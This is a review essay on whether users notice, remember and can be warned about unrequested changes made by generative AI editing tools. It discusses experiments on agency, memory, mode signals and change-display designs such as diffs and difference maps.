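People who notice something unexpected in a result still have to decide how much of it they caused. In *Who did it?*, Didion, Wolski and colleagues (2024) studied this with 28 people and an image editor that sometimes added content nobody had asked for.

Participants saw 48 AI-generated pictures of lions and people. Each had a red dot, usually around the nose, and a marked area where the participant could click to move that point. A fraction of a second after the click, the picture changed in one of four ways:

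- realistic: the same lion or person, with its head turned as requested
- changed: the head turned, but the lion had become a fox, for example, or the adult a child
- distorted: a warped version of the original face
- abstract: shapes and colours with no recognisable subject

The researchers measured the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, in two ways. The first was to ask participants how strongly they felt that they had created the picture. The second relied on an effect called temporal binding: people tend to experience an action and its result as closer together in time than they really were. After each click, participants estimated how long the picture had taken to change, and the researchers calculated:

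binding = actual delay − estimated delay

If the picture changed after 450 milliseconds and the participant guessed 350, the score was 100. Psychologists often treat a higher score as a sign that the person felt more in control while acting, before thinking about it.

Participants took the most credit for realistic pictures, less for changed and distorted ones, and the least for abstract ones. The binding measure, by contrast, was highest for abstract pictures and did not differ detectably among the other three kinds.

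Didion and colleagues attribute the divergence to when each response forms. Binding arises during the action, while the rating comes afterwards, when people look at the result and work out a plausible story about their part in it. If they turned a lion's head and got a fox, their own action doesn't explain the result, so they give some of the credit to the AI. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that participants just rated how different the new picture was from the old one. The high binding scores may have occurred because a screen full of strange shapes excited or distracted people enough to alter their sense of time.

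The researchers conclude that a tool can add new content without disrupting the user's sense of agency, which seems too strong. Binding did not distinguish turned heads from warped faces either, and it was highest for the pictures that least resembled what participants had asked for. Given these results and only 28 participants, the measure could easily have missed a real difference between a lion and a fox.

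In the ratings, people took less credit when the tool went beyond their request, but they could do so only because they noticed the change, and a fox in place of a lion is hard to miss. If the tool had instead altered a few leaves in the background, participants who overlooked the change would presumably have claimed the whole picture as their own.

### Remembering what came from AI

People often have to say how they used AI long after they finished the work, for instance when a journal asks for a disclosure. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested how well people remember this in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025). They had 184 participants propose five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic in the oceans, and then write one sentence about each idea. Participants took half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini.

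About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. Very few had expected a memory test. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how often people answered correctly.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
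|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Self | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Self | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. When people had written a sentence about the AI's idea, they usually claimed the idea as well. The test probably contributed to this by showing only the sentence and not the original keywords. A sentence in a person's own style makes the idea behind it seem theirs too, and 58% of participants mentioned using tone, length or other features of style to decide. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people truly remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, and guessed the rest.

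Participants' confidence was no guide to their accuracy in these cases. For AI ideas they had expressed in their own words, they rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and they were less than one point more confident when right than when wrong.

The third row of the table comes closest to an AI edit of someone's own draft, because the thought is the writer's and the wording is the model's. Writers later mistook about one in five of these sentences for their own work. They made the opposite mistake more often, crediting AI with 36% of the ideas they had thought of themselves. A writer who relies on memory could therefore disclose too much or too little AI use.

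Participants alternated between working alone and with AI, first on eight sets of ideas and then on 40 sentences, in about 75 minutes. This probably made it harder than in normal work to remember which contributions were theirs and which were the AI's. But they knew when they were using the chatbot, unlike many users of AI features in familiar software. Someone who never realised that a crop tool had generated part of a picture can't recall it later.

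### When the edited version replaces the memory

An edit can also affect what people remember of the original. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. One group of 50 then saw the same photographs again. Another group saw them after the researchers had altered 12 with Photoshop's AI, for example by adding a stop sign or changing a woman's expression. Two further groups saw short AI-generated videos, one group's made from the original photographs and the other's from the altered ones. Everyone then answered questions about the photographs they had seen first.

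| What people saw the second time | False memories of the original details |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 19% |
| Videos made from the originals | 24% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31% |
| Videos made from the edited photographs | 39% |

The edited versions caused these errors even though participants had been told to expect "filtered" images and saw them labelled as AI-enhanced. People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about 19% more confident in their false memories than people who saw no edits.

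As the first row shows, people who saw the same unaltered photographs twice within a few minutes still got 19% of the details wrong. Memory is a poor substitute for the original file even before an edit interferes with it. Elizabeth Laraki could settle her doubts about her profile picture only because she still had the original.

The experiment used strangers' pictures, a delay of minutes and edits made by someone else. People may remember their own photographs better and be more careful with changes they asked for. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people will eventually forget their own edits and be misled in the same way, but they leave this to future research.

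### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies had people edit something with a generative feature inside an ordinary program and then report what the feature had changed, though each covers part of that situation.

| Study | Who or what made the change | What participants had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rensink and colleagues | The researchers | What is changing? |
| Beck and colleagues | The researchers | What just changed? |
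| Hedderich and colleagues | A model with different prompts | How do these texts differ? |
| *What Lies Beneath?* | A model update | Is this a different model? |
| Didion and colleagues | An AI tool that participants operated | Did I create this? |
| Zindulka and colleagues | A chatbot that participants operated | Did this come from me or AI? |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | The researchers, using AI | What did the original show? |

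The perception experiments can approximate what a user notices when looking at a result, and the memory experiments what the user believes later. *Who did it?* comes closest to the whole situation, because participants operated a tool that did more than they had asked. But the tool's changes were hard to overlook, and the researchers asked participants about credit, not about what had changed.

Based on these studies, many users would probably miss unrequested changes, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate what share. For example, 38% of participants in a student experiment noticed a swapped object, but the share of people who would notice an altered sleeve in their own holiday photograph could be much higher or lower.

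A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask people to widen or retouch their own pictures, half using a generative tool and half using a conventional one. Software would compare the files to record what had changed, and participants would describe what they thought had changed, first from the result alone and then with the original beside it. The first description would show how much people miss in normal use, and the second would show how much of that they could find by comparing the two pictures.

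## Does it help to tell users before the tool acts?

People are poor at finding changes after an edit, so it seems sensible to prepare them before the tool runs. Developers can do this by explaining how the tool works or by adding a signal to the command, such as an icon, a name or a notice. Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly on tasks other than editing finished work.

### An explanation that seemed to backfire

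Rismani and colleagues tested whether people who understand an AI writing assistant are better at catching its mistakes. They chose 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing tools. During an in-person session, each participant wrote a letter with an assistant that sometimes made errors.

Whenever participants pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the letter. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Participants could insert, edit or ignore a suggestion, and could type instructions in a separate box to steer the next ones.

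Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces a set of suggestions, how the software filters them, and how the text already on the page affects what comes next. Everyone then took a short quiz and had up to 20 minutes to write about 300 words applying for a customer service job.

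The fuller explanation improved people's understanding. With it, 79% of the second group knew that the software filters the suggestions, compared with 21% of the first. But Grammarly, a proofreading program, found more errors in the second group's letters, which the researchers had expected to be better. The difference was moderate, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67), or roughly two extra corrections in a 300-word letter if scores varied about equally in both groups.

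| Measure | Video on use only | Video on use and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Requests that led to an accepted suggestion | 65% | 69% |
| Share of the letter that people typed themselves | 61% | 58% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted suggestions with errors, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| "Easy to use", out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
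| "The suggestions were error-free", out of 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they asked the assistant for suggestions, accepted or edited them, or gave it instructions. The researchers' own ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ either.

To find out where the extra errors came from, Rismani and colleagues counted the flawed suggestions that people had accepted. Of the suggestions each group accepted, 23% were flawed in the group with the fuller explanation and 15% in the other group. Choosing at random would have given about 40%, so both groups were clearly avoiding flawed suggestions. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the analysis was exploratory, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

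Participants knew the suggestions were unreliable. The paper reports in one place that all of them noticed errors, and in another that most did. A person can evidently know that a tool makes mistakes and still let particular ones through.

### Overtrust and other readings

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanation led people to rely on the assistant more than they should have, perhaps because it made the assistant seem competent. The higher ratings for ease of use fit this account, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. One participant who had seen the longer video also said they could use the suggestions effectively or dismiss bad ones.

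Other results fit overtrust less well. If the explanation had made people trust the assistant more, they would probably have asked for more suggestions or accepted a clearly larger share of them, but they did neither. Both groups also firmly disagreed that the suggestions were error-free. Any overtrust seems to have affected only how carefully people checked the wording of suggestions they already liked. The researchers also note that people given the explanation may have paid more attention to the content of suggestions and less to their spelling.

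The length of the video could also matter. The first quiz question asked whether the assistant was a tool that "does not rely on AI". Only 79% of the group that watched nine minutes answered it correctly, compared with everyone in the other group. Rismani and colleagues think people misread the question, and mention the longer video as a possible reason. If the video tired people enough to misread a simple question, it might also have made them worse proofreaders.

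The groups also differed in their share of native English speakers, which was two-thirds among those who saw the short video and 42% among the others. When the researchers took this into account, the difference in accepted errors per word became weaker, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. They do not report the same check for the main result, the errors in the finished letters.

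A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions that the short-video group accepted, compared with 11% for the group given the fuller explanation. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but the reversal shows how easily such small groups can produce opposite results. The main study is therefore weak evidence that explanations make people less careful, but it is a good reason not to assume the opposite.

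### What an explanation should contain

In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender works. Participants quickly came to understand it accurately, and those whose understanding improved most were more likely to get it working to their satisfaction. Effort may explain part of this link, because people who pay attention to the lesson probably also work harder on the recommender.

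Participants in the two studies had to use their knowledge for different tasks. A listener who wants better recommendations has to change what the system does, so knowing what it responds to helps. A letter writer looking for a spelling mistake only needs to read the sentence, and knowing that software filtered it first doesn't make the mistake easier to see.

Someone checking a generative edit is in between. As in Westbrook, the user mainly needs the functional knowledge that a request to change one thing can alter the rest of the picture. Rismani and colleagues' longer video explained where suggestions come from, but its listed topics do not include how often suggestions are wrong or what kinds of mistakes to expect. A shorter video with a warning about errors might have worked better than either, but they did not test one.

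People do hold mistaken ideas that an explanation could correct. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied 17 artists and hobbyists who made pictures with an AI tool. Ten of the 17 said beforehand that they understood how such tools work. Yet five participants thought the AI searches for images online and combines them, and five others thought it retrieves results from an existing collection. Someone with either belief might easily assume that an extended photograph shows what was really outside the frame.

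Each participant completed some tasks alone and others with a plain-language guide illustrated like a comic. The guide showed how a model learns patterns from labelled pictures and why it may leave out part of a long request. Sixteen of the 17 said the guide helped them understand how the AI turns text into pictures, and 15 said the same about tasks that started from an image. One woman had believed that a more detailed request always produced a more detailed picture. After the guide, she suggested that the model had missed her instruction to zoom in because it gave more weight to other words.

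On five-point scales, participants were somewhat less confused with the guide (2.3 against 2.7) and more satisfied with their results (3.9 against 3.4). Liu and colleagues treat these ratings as context for the interviews, not as a test of the guide. Self-reports of confusion can also be misleading. One man rated himself "not confused" about a task that required him to produce a cat, although his first few pictures didn't contain one. He admitted some confusion only when the interviewer asked about it.

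Four participants resisted the guide because they felt it might limit their creativity. "I just kind of go off my own intuition," one said. In a separate survey of 159 artists and hobbyists, only 13% preferred to learn from the tool maker's tutorials, while 53% preferred third-party tutorials and 30% preferred to experiment. All these people were interested in AI image tools. Someone who only wants to crop a photo has even less reason to open a tutorial, so a company that puts its warnings in tutorials will probably miss the users who need them most.

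How an explanation is presented matters as well as what it contains. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. Readers who opened the details step by step took in more than readers of a summary, without reporting much more mental effort. Readers who saw all the details at once did not consistently write better critiques of the system than those who read only a summary. Readers tended to prefer summaries because they were comfortable to read, so an explanation that users like may still leave out what they need.

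Two studies give similar design advice. Rismani and colleagues recommend short explanations tied to particular outputs, simple signs of uncertainty, and controls that let people request, edit and reject suggestions. Liu and colleagues recommend optional help when someone needs it, with unexpected results used as examples to learn from. Both recommendations are reasonable inferences from what participants said, but neither study tested a tool built that way.

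However, waiting for an unexpected result before offering help fails when the user misses the change, because they will not know to ask. At least one sentence about what the tool may alter therefore has to appear without a request.

### A pink screen and a foot pedal

A signal at the moment of use doesn't depend on users having read a tutorial. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) reports some of the most informative experiments on such signals, which used the text editor vi. In one of vi's modes the letter keys type text, and in the other some of them move the cursor. People who lose track of the mode type commands into their document or issue commands when they mean to type.

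The researchers recruited 12 experienced users of vi and 12 people who had never used it. Participants had to insert a word after every capitalised word in a document. Every few seconds, a second computer interrupted them with a beep, and they had to click on a number there before returning to the text. By then they might have forgotten which mode the editor was in.

Each participant tried four versions of the editor. In two, they switched modes by pressing keys. In the other two, they held down a foot pedal while typing text. One version of each kind also turned the whole screen dark pink in typing mode.

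Both the pink screen and the pedal reduced mode errors, but the pedal had a larger effect. The way people switched modes accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, while the screen colour accounted for 4% to 5%. People also resumed work faster after an interruption when they had the pedal, but the colour made no detectable difference. For the experienced users, adding the colour to the pedal didn't help further.

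People could miss even a visual signal as conspicuous as the screen turning pink, while the feeling of pressing a pedal with a foot is harder to ignore. Sellen and colleagues point out that the experienced users may have been looking at the screen without checking the mode.

A second experiment tested whether the advantage came from using a foot or from having to hold something down. Fifteen experienced users compared the held pedal with the keyboard and with a pedal that they pressed once to start typing and again to stop. On the stricter count, they made about as many mode errors with the press-once pedal as with the keyboard, and significantly fewer with the held pedal than with either. Eleven of the 15 also liked the held pedal best. The held pedal helped because users had to keep the mode active themselves.

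Photoshop's crop tool uses the weaker arrangement, because the software maintains the Fill setting. A designer could instead have the tool call the model only if the user holds down a key while dragging the frame outward, and otherwise leave a blank margin. Releasing the key would end the choice.

This idea is untested and has drawbacks. In the second experiment, people pressed or released the held pedal a fraction of a second too early or late about once each. New users might never discover a hidden key, and some people find it difficult to hold a key while dragging. Like any other mode signal, a held key could not correct the belief that generated scenery is accurate.

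### Signals at the edge of vision

In the vi experiments, people changed the mode themselves. When software changes it, they need a signal they will notice while busy with something else. Nikolic and Sarter tested such signals with instructor pilots in a desktop flight simulator. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes that experiment and a related study of touch.

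While the pilots flew and watched for other traffic, the researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. One group had the ordinary mode display, another had a more conspicuous version, and a third had a coloured strip across the bottom of both monitors that they could see without looking directly at it.

Pilots with either of the new displays detected significantly more changes and responded faster, without doing worse on their other tasks. The colours also showed which of two kinds of change had occurred. Across 576 changes in these two groups, pilots mistook one kind for the other once, not counting changes they failed to notice. Sarter writes that they still missed a considerable number.

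Signals that pilots could feel worked better. In the related study, small devices on the wrist vibrated when the mode changed, and pilots detected nearly all the changes even during the busiest tasks. The two kinds of change used different positions on the wrist, and pilots misread 7 of 168 signals.

A later experiment helps explain why the coloured displays were less effective. People detected fewer of the signals when the background was moving and contained similar colours. A photo editor is often full of colour too, so a small coloured icon may be harder to notice there than in a designer's mock-up. A coloured border around the area the model is about to fill might work better, because it would be close to where the user is looking. The pilot experiments cannot show how much better, because monitoring displays is part of a pilot's job.

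### What current signals tell users

Before running a generative edit, a user needs to know whether AI is involved, whether it will make new content, and which parts of the work it may affect. Current signals differ in how much of this information they provide, and even a signal that is easy to see can provide little of it.

| Signal | AI is involved | New content | What may be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
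| Sparkle icon | Only to users who know the convention | No | No |
| "Generative" in a command's name | Implied | Yes | Partly, through the rest of the name |
| Photoshop's AI Assisted workspace | Yes | Implied by the prompt box | No |
| Cost in generative credits | Implied | Yes | No |
| "Restyle with AI" in WhatsApp | Yes | Not directly | The style, but without limits |
| Apple's italics for summaries | Only to users who know the convention | Only to users who know the convention | Yes, the words in italics |

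The sparkle icon, usually one or more four-pointed stars, gives users the least information. Software makers put it on chatbots, search boxes and buttons that rewrite text, so even someone who recognises it as a sign of AI cannot tell whether the feature will answer a question or alter a document. Before generative AI, stars and magic wands also marked automatic photo corrections, which only adjusted existing pixels. A user who learned that meaning could expect the new icon to brighten the picture.

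A command's name can give users more information. Users can tell from "Generative Expand" that the software will generate something, probably in the added area, while "Remove" gives no hint of new content. But this only helps people who know what "generative" means. Few companies would advertise a feature as "Fill with invented scenery," though most people would find that name clearer.

WhatsApp's "Restyle with AI" names the technology and describes the result before the user starts the edit. But "restyle" suggests a new look for the same picture, much as a filter gives a photo warmer colours, and doesn't make clear whether the faces, clothes and lettering will stay the same. An extra line such as "This may change faces and small details" would address what users are most likely to misjudge.

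Photoshop now has a separate workspace for AI. *Who is Photoshop for now?*, a blog post by the photographer Dewis about version 27.10.0, describes an AI Assisted Editor that replaces the familiar layers and tools with a layout built around written prompts. Adobe calls the older workspace the "Pro Editor". A user who has switched to the AI workspace is unlikely to forget it, because the whole program looks different.

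Users can safely conclude that a model will do the work in the AI workspace, but they can't rule that out in the other workspace. Photoshop's familiar tools still include generative ones, such as the crop tool's fill option, and Dewis reports that the program's taskbar now has a "Prompt to Edit" button that can change an entire image. Having a separate AI area might make users more likely to assume, wrongly, that no model is involved elsewhere.

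Photoshop also shows the cost of a generation in credits before the user presses the button. Adobe presumably meant this as a price, but it also warns users that the edit is generative. Dewis writes about pausing to wonder whether another attempt is worth a credit, and contrasts this with twenty years of using the Curves adjustment without ever asking whether it was affordable. A charge therefore distinguishes generative edits from ordinary ones more clearly than many icons do. However, users would lose this warning if Adobe made a generative command free, and the charge doesn't show what the edit will alter.

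Apple uses italics to mark AI summaries of iPhone notifications, so the label appears on the result instead of the command. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary under its name had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The following month, Apple suspended summaries for news apps in a test version of its software and put the remaining summaries in italics.

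Unlike the other signals, italics show exactly which words the software wrote. But publishers have long used italics for emphasis and titles, so a reader has to learn what they mean here. Italics also cannot show which part of a summary is wrong. A reader who knew that AI had written the Mangione summary would have had a reason to doubt it, but would still have needed to open the original story to check it. Pausing the news summaries was the stronger remedy because it removed the false headlines.

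### Ignored warnings and interruptions

Designers can reasonably object that users ignore warnings, and that warnings which are hard to ignore disrupt work. Experiments support both objections. Pilots miss many mode changes even when a green box highlights them, and vi users made mode errors even with a pink screen. On the second objection, Bailey and Konstan (2006) measured how interruptions affect computer users, and they recommend holding notices until a person reaches a break between tasks.

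Sarter describes a similar trade-off in a 1999 study by McFarlane, which compared several ways of interrupting people. People responded promptly to immediate interruptions, but made more errors in the work that was interrupted. When they could choose when to respond, they did continuous tasks most accurately, but risked dealing with the interruption too late.

After giving a command, the user of a generative editing tool usually waits several seconds for the result, a break that pilots often don't get in the cockpit. A sentence on the waiting screen, such as "The model is redrawing the whole picture", would not interrupt anything, and the user would see it just before inspecting the result, when it is most useful. Some people will look away while they wait, so the sentence should stay on the screen when the picture appears.

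Users would soon stop noticing a message that appeared after every edit. It is better to vary the signal with the risk. Sarter cites alarms that indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, and reports that under heavy workload these help operators decide whether to interrupt their work better than simple on-off alarms do. An editing program could likewise show no message when it restores every pixel outside a marked area, show a line of text when it redraws the picture, and ask for confirmation only when it is about to overwrite the sole copy of the original.

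Telling users beforehand requires the program to identify which kind of edit it is about to make, which is feasible because the developer chose the method. But no program can list the individual changes before the model has run. It can only show users where changes are possible, which is anywhere in the picture if the tool redraws all of it.

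## Which displays let users see what was changed?

After an edit, software usually has both the old and new versions, so it can show the user the differences. Programmers and co-authors have relied on such displays for decades. These displays work best when the changes are few and separate, but a generative tool may replace everything at once.

### What a display has to answer

In Canmore, a small Canadian town, developers and the town's administrative office sent a plan for a new subdivision back and forth, revising it each time. One version added a gate across the main entrance. The office approved the plan without noticing the gate, and the town discovered the mistake only after the developers had built it. Many residents felt that a gated enclave violated the town's sense of community. The developers denied trying to hide the gate and said they had told a staff member about it. The staff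 said the gate was a small mark on a complex drawing with many other changes.

*A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) describes what people need to know when somebody else has changed shared work. They first need to know whether anything has changed, and a display should let them see this with almost no effort. They may then want to know where the changes are, who made them, what they were, how and when they happened, and why.

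Someone who has just run an AI tool already knows who made the changes and when. The tool's reasons matter less than its results, so the main remaining questions are what changed and where. With generative edits, the user also needs to know how much changed, because a light correction and a complete rewrite call for different kinds of checking, and whether the new version contains any claim that the old one did not. Even a tiny change can add a claim, as in the gate example.

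Most of the displays that Tam and Greenberg reviewed were made for text and program code. Some highlight changes in the document, some describe them in the margin, and others mark them on a miniature of the whole file or replay the edits in order. They found far fewer for drawings, photographs and plans, the kind of document that caused the trouble in Canmore.

### Lists, circles and replays

*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reviews two experiments that compared several of these ideas on a simulated radar screen. Students watched aircraft move around a ship and reported threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. Sometimes they had to do mental arithmetic for a minute and then catch up on what they had missed.

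Students in the first experiment correctly identified 34% of the critical changes when they saw only the current map. A written list of changes next to the map helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve results further. The best display linked the list to the map. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft, selecting an aircraft highlighted its entries, and students could sort the list. On a crowded map, students identified changes 80% faster with the linked list than with no help, and 40% faster than with the circles.

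The second experiment added a replay, at 20 times normal speed, of the period students had missed. Students detected about 60% of the significant changes with it, the same as with no help. Marking the changes during the replay raised this to nearly 80%, and the linked list raised it to 100%. The replay gave students another chance to see each change, but they still had to spot it. Users who are shown the old and new versions of a document also have to find the changes themselves.

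Smallman and St. John were testing their own invention, and another team got a different result. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), 51 students had to spot changes while also classifying aircraft and firing missiles at hostile ones. Those with the linked list missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with the list also rated the work as more mentally demanding, let more attackers hit the ship, and more often looked at a changed aircraft without registering the change. They spent only about 2% of the time looking at the list. The list did help another group whose only task was to spot changes.

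A list of changes therefore seems to help people who can stop and read it. The list in the later study also recorded every change, including the harmless ones, which made up 25 of the 33 in each four-minute session. A person who has just edited a photo can usually pause to review it, but someone polishing forty e-mails in a morning has less time to stop, more like the busy radar operators.

### How software finds the differences in a text

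What programmers call a diff shows what someone added, deleted or replaced between two versions of a text. To make one, software commonly looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other words come between them. It then marks the rest of the old version as deleted and the rest of the new version as added.

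The program finds this series by filling in a grid. L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one:

- if word i of the old text matches word j of the new text, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1
- otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1)

L is 0 when either text is empty. Here is the grid for "can probably deliver" and "can deliver":

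| | can | deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **can** | 1 | 1 |
| **probably** | 1 | 1 |
| **deliver** | 1 | 2 |

The 2 in the bottom corner means the texts share two words in the same order. The program works back from that corner and pairs "deliver" with "deliver" and "can" with "can". "Probably" has no match, so the program marks it as deleted.

A diff shows every change, because applying its marks to the old text must produce the new text exactly. But it does not account for meaning. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on text revision, point out that it often groups edits that do different things and fails to recognise paraphrases and moved text. If a paragraph moves from page 1 to page 3, for example, the diff shows one long deletion and one long addition, and the reader has to work out that both contain the same text.

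Newer methods match passages by meaning. The software splits both versions into paragraphs or sentences and pairs the most similar ones, often using a language model. It then looks within each pair for corresponding phrases, even if they share no words. Lan and colleagues call this semantic span alignment. It produces fewer and more readable differences, but each pairing is an estimate, so the software may pair the wrong phrases or treat two as equivalent when they are not.

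### One e-mail, three displays

Suppose someone asks an AI tool to polish a short e-mail they wrote. The tool might make light corrections or rewrite the whole message, but in both cases it changes the date and removes the word "probably".

```
Original:  Hi Sam, we can probably deliver the chairs on 12 June.
           Let me know if thats ok.

Light:     Hi Sam, we can deliver the chairs on 21 June.
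           Let me know if that's OK.

Full:      Dear Sam, I am pleased to confirm that the chairs will
           arrive on 21 June. Please let me know whether this
           suits you.
```

Three kinds of display would reveal different things about these edits:

| Display | Light polish | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Character diff | Marks all four changes, but shows the new date as a "1" that has moved | Puts marks in almost every word |
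| Span diff | Pairs "12 June" with "21 June" and shows that "probably" is gone | Pairs "can probably deliver" with "will arrive", and "12 June" with "21 June" |
| New-information flag | Should flag the date but may ignore the missing "probably" | Should flag the date and may flag "confirm" |

A character diff compares letters and digits instead of whole words. The diff for the light polish is easy to read, but the date change looks like a corrected typo because the program keeps the 2 and moves the 1 to the other side of it.

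The full rewrite produces far more marks. A word-by-word diff shows 10 deletions and 16 additions, compared with 4 and 3 for the light polish, because only 7 of the original 17 words survive in order. A character diff is worse because it also matches stray letters. If it lined up "probably" with "pleased", it would keep the "p" and the "a" and mark the other 11 letters. All these marks are correct, but the user will probably give up on them and read only the new e-mail, in which 21 June looks as plausible as 12 June.

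A span diff works better for the rewrite because it shows the two dates side by side. The user still has to notice that "will arrive" is a firmer commitment than "can probably deliver".

A new-information flag is a label on any edit that adds something the old text did not contain. It marks an edit that introduces a wrong date but not one that fixes an apostrophe. A flag limited to new facts may miss the deletion of "probably", which adds no fact but turns a guess into a promise. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same kind of change in a student's essay, where a grammar edit removed "perhaps". The flag should therefore also cover changes in certainty.

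### Accepting edits one at a time

One way to keep a diff readable is to have the model return patches instead of a full rewrite. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built and tested InkSync, a text editor that works this way. It shows the deleted and added words of each patch in place, and the user accepts or dismisses each patch.

Fifty-two people, most of them office workers, took part in a comparison of six versions of the editor. Each person used three versions, spending five minutes with each to correct a travel agency's e-mail and tailor it to a customer. Errors included informal phrases as well as mistakes, and suggestions were recommendations suited to the customer or destination.

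| Version | Errors left | Suggestions added | "I felt in control", out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Chat beside the text, with changes copied by hand | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Automatic corrections of typos and tone | 7.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Requests about a selected passage | 12.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Chat whose edits appear in the text | 11.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| All the AI features together | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

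Comparing the two chat versions is the fairest test of showing edits in place. The version that showed edits in place had slightly better results on both tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. People worked faster with it, preferred it, and found its suggestions much easier to integrate (4.3 versus 3.2 out of 5).

These are good reasons to build such an editor, but they don't show that people knew what had changed. Laban and colleagues measured e-mail quality and users' opinions, but did not test what users could say about the edits afterwards. About 15% of the e-mails written with a chat or passage-request feature contained a major factual error, such as a recommendation to visit a zoo that had closed, compared with 6% of the others. People can evidently accept a clearly marked edit without checking whether it is true.

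### Warnings, checks and audits

In InkSync, the model also flagged edits that added new information as it wrote them. To check the flags, Laban and colleagues hid the labels on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged edits and judged the edits by hand. They agreed with the model on 97.5%, and the five disagreements were borderline cases. This is a strong result for GPT-4, a 2023 model, though it comes from a small sample of marketing e-mails. The flag only shows that an edit adds information, not whether the information is correct.

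A second study tested whether the flag helps people keep errors out. Laban and colleagues secretly instructed the model to give wrong information about half the time, and 35 people used it to write about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. They did one task with no extra help. In another, flagged edits came with a warning and a "Verify" button that suggested web searches. In a third, they checked an e-mail that someone had already edited, using a view that highlighted all the remaining AI text and marked new information in yellow.

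| Support | Inaccurate edits rejected or caught |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Warning and verification while editing | 43.5% |
| Warning and verification, then an audit | 73% |

The warnings nearly doubled the share of bad edits that people rejected, but more than half still got into the e-mails. People did much better still in the audit, perhaps because they had nothing to write and could concentrate on checking, like the radar operators whose only task was to spot changes. If everyone did the tasks in the listed order, practice may also explain some of the improvement.

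The model made about three false suggestions in each five-minute session, far more than most people would see in ordinary use, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. Later evidence suggests that choosing edits one at a time is a weak safeguard by itself. In a study by Rismani and colleagues, cover-letter writers picked suggestions individually and still accepted some that contained language errors.

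Web searches also work better for some errors than others. A search can show that a zoo has closed, but not that the chairs were due on 12 June. The original text is usually the best evidence of a change to the user's own information, so a warning about the date should show the original date next to the new one.

### Comparing two pictures

The simplest display in image software puts the original and edited pictures side by side. A slider display lays one over the other, with a movable divider between them. Both let the user inspect details, but the user has to find the changes, as in the radar replay.

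Switching instantly between the pictures in the same position should work better if little has changed. The change then draws attention, as it did in Rensink and colleagues' experiments when no blank screen separated the pictures. A slow fade, a loading screen or a redraw of the whole picture would remove this advantage.

A difference map finds the changes for the user. For every pixel, the software calculates:

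difference = |new brightness − old brightness|

A difference map colours the pixels that changed by more than a set threshold. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a tool redraws a photo of a table. The tabletop changes from 200 to 203, which nobody would notice, while a dark package disappears and its pixels go from 90 to 200. With a threshold of 10, the map leaves the tabletop uncoloured and colours the area where the package was.

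Redrawing can defeat this method too. If the model shifts the whole scene by two pixels, the edges of every object are highlighted, so the software has to line up the pictures first. Raising the threshold hides small shifts but may also hide faint lettering. The map also measures how much the pixels changed, which is a poor guide to importance, since a new digit on a banknote covers far fewer pixels than a harmless change in the shadows.

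When a feature puts its changes on a separate layer, as Photoshop's Generative Expand does, users can hide the layer to see exactly which area the model filled, without comparing versions. They still have to judge what the new material conveys, and saving the picture as a JPEG merges the layer into the rest of the image. A layer is also of little help when the model has redrawn everything, because it then contains the whole picture.

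The radar experiments suggest another design, a short list of changes linked to the picture. An entry might read "package missing, upper left", and selecting it would show the old and new versions of that corner. An image-recognition model would have to write the entries and could miss some changes, so the user would still need access to the full comparison.

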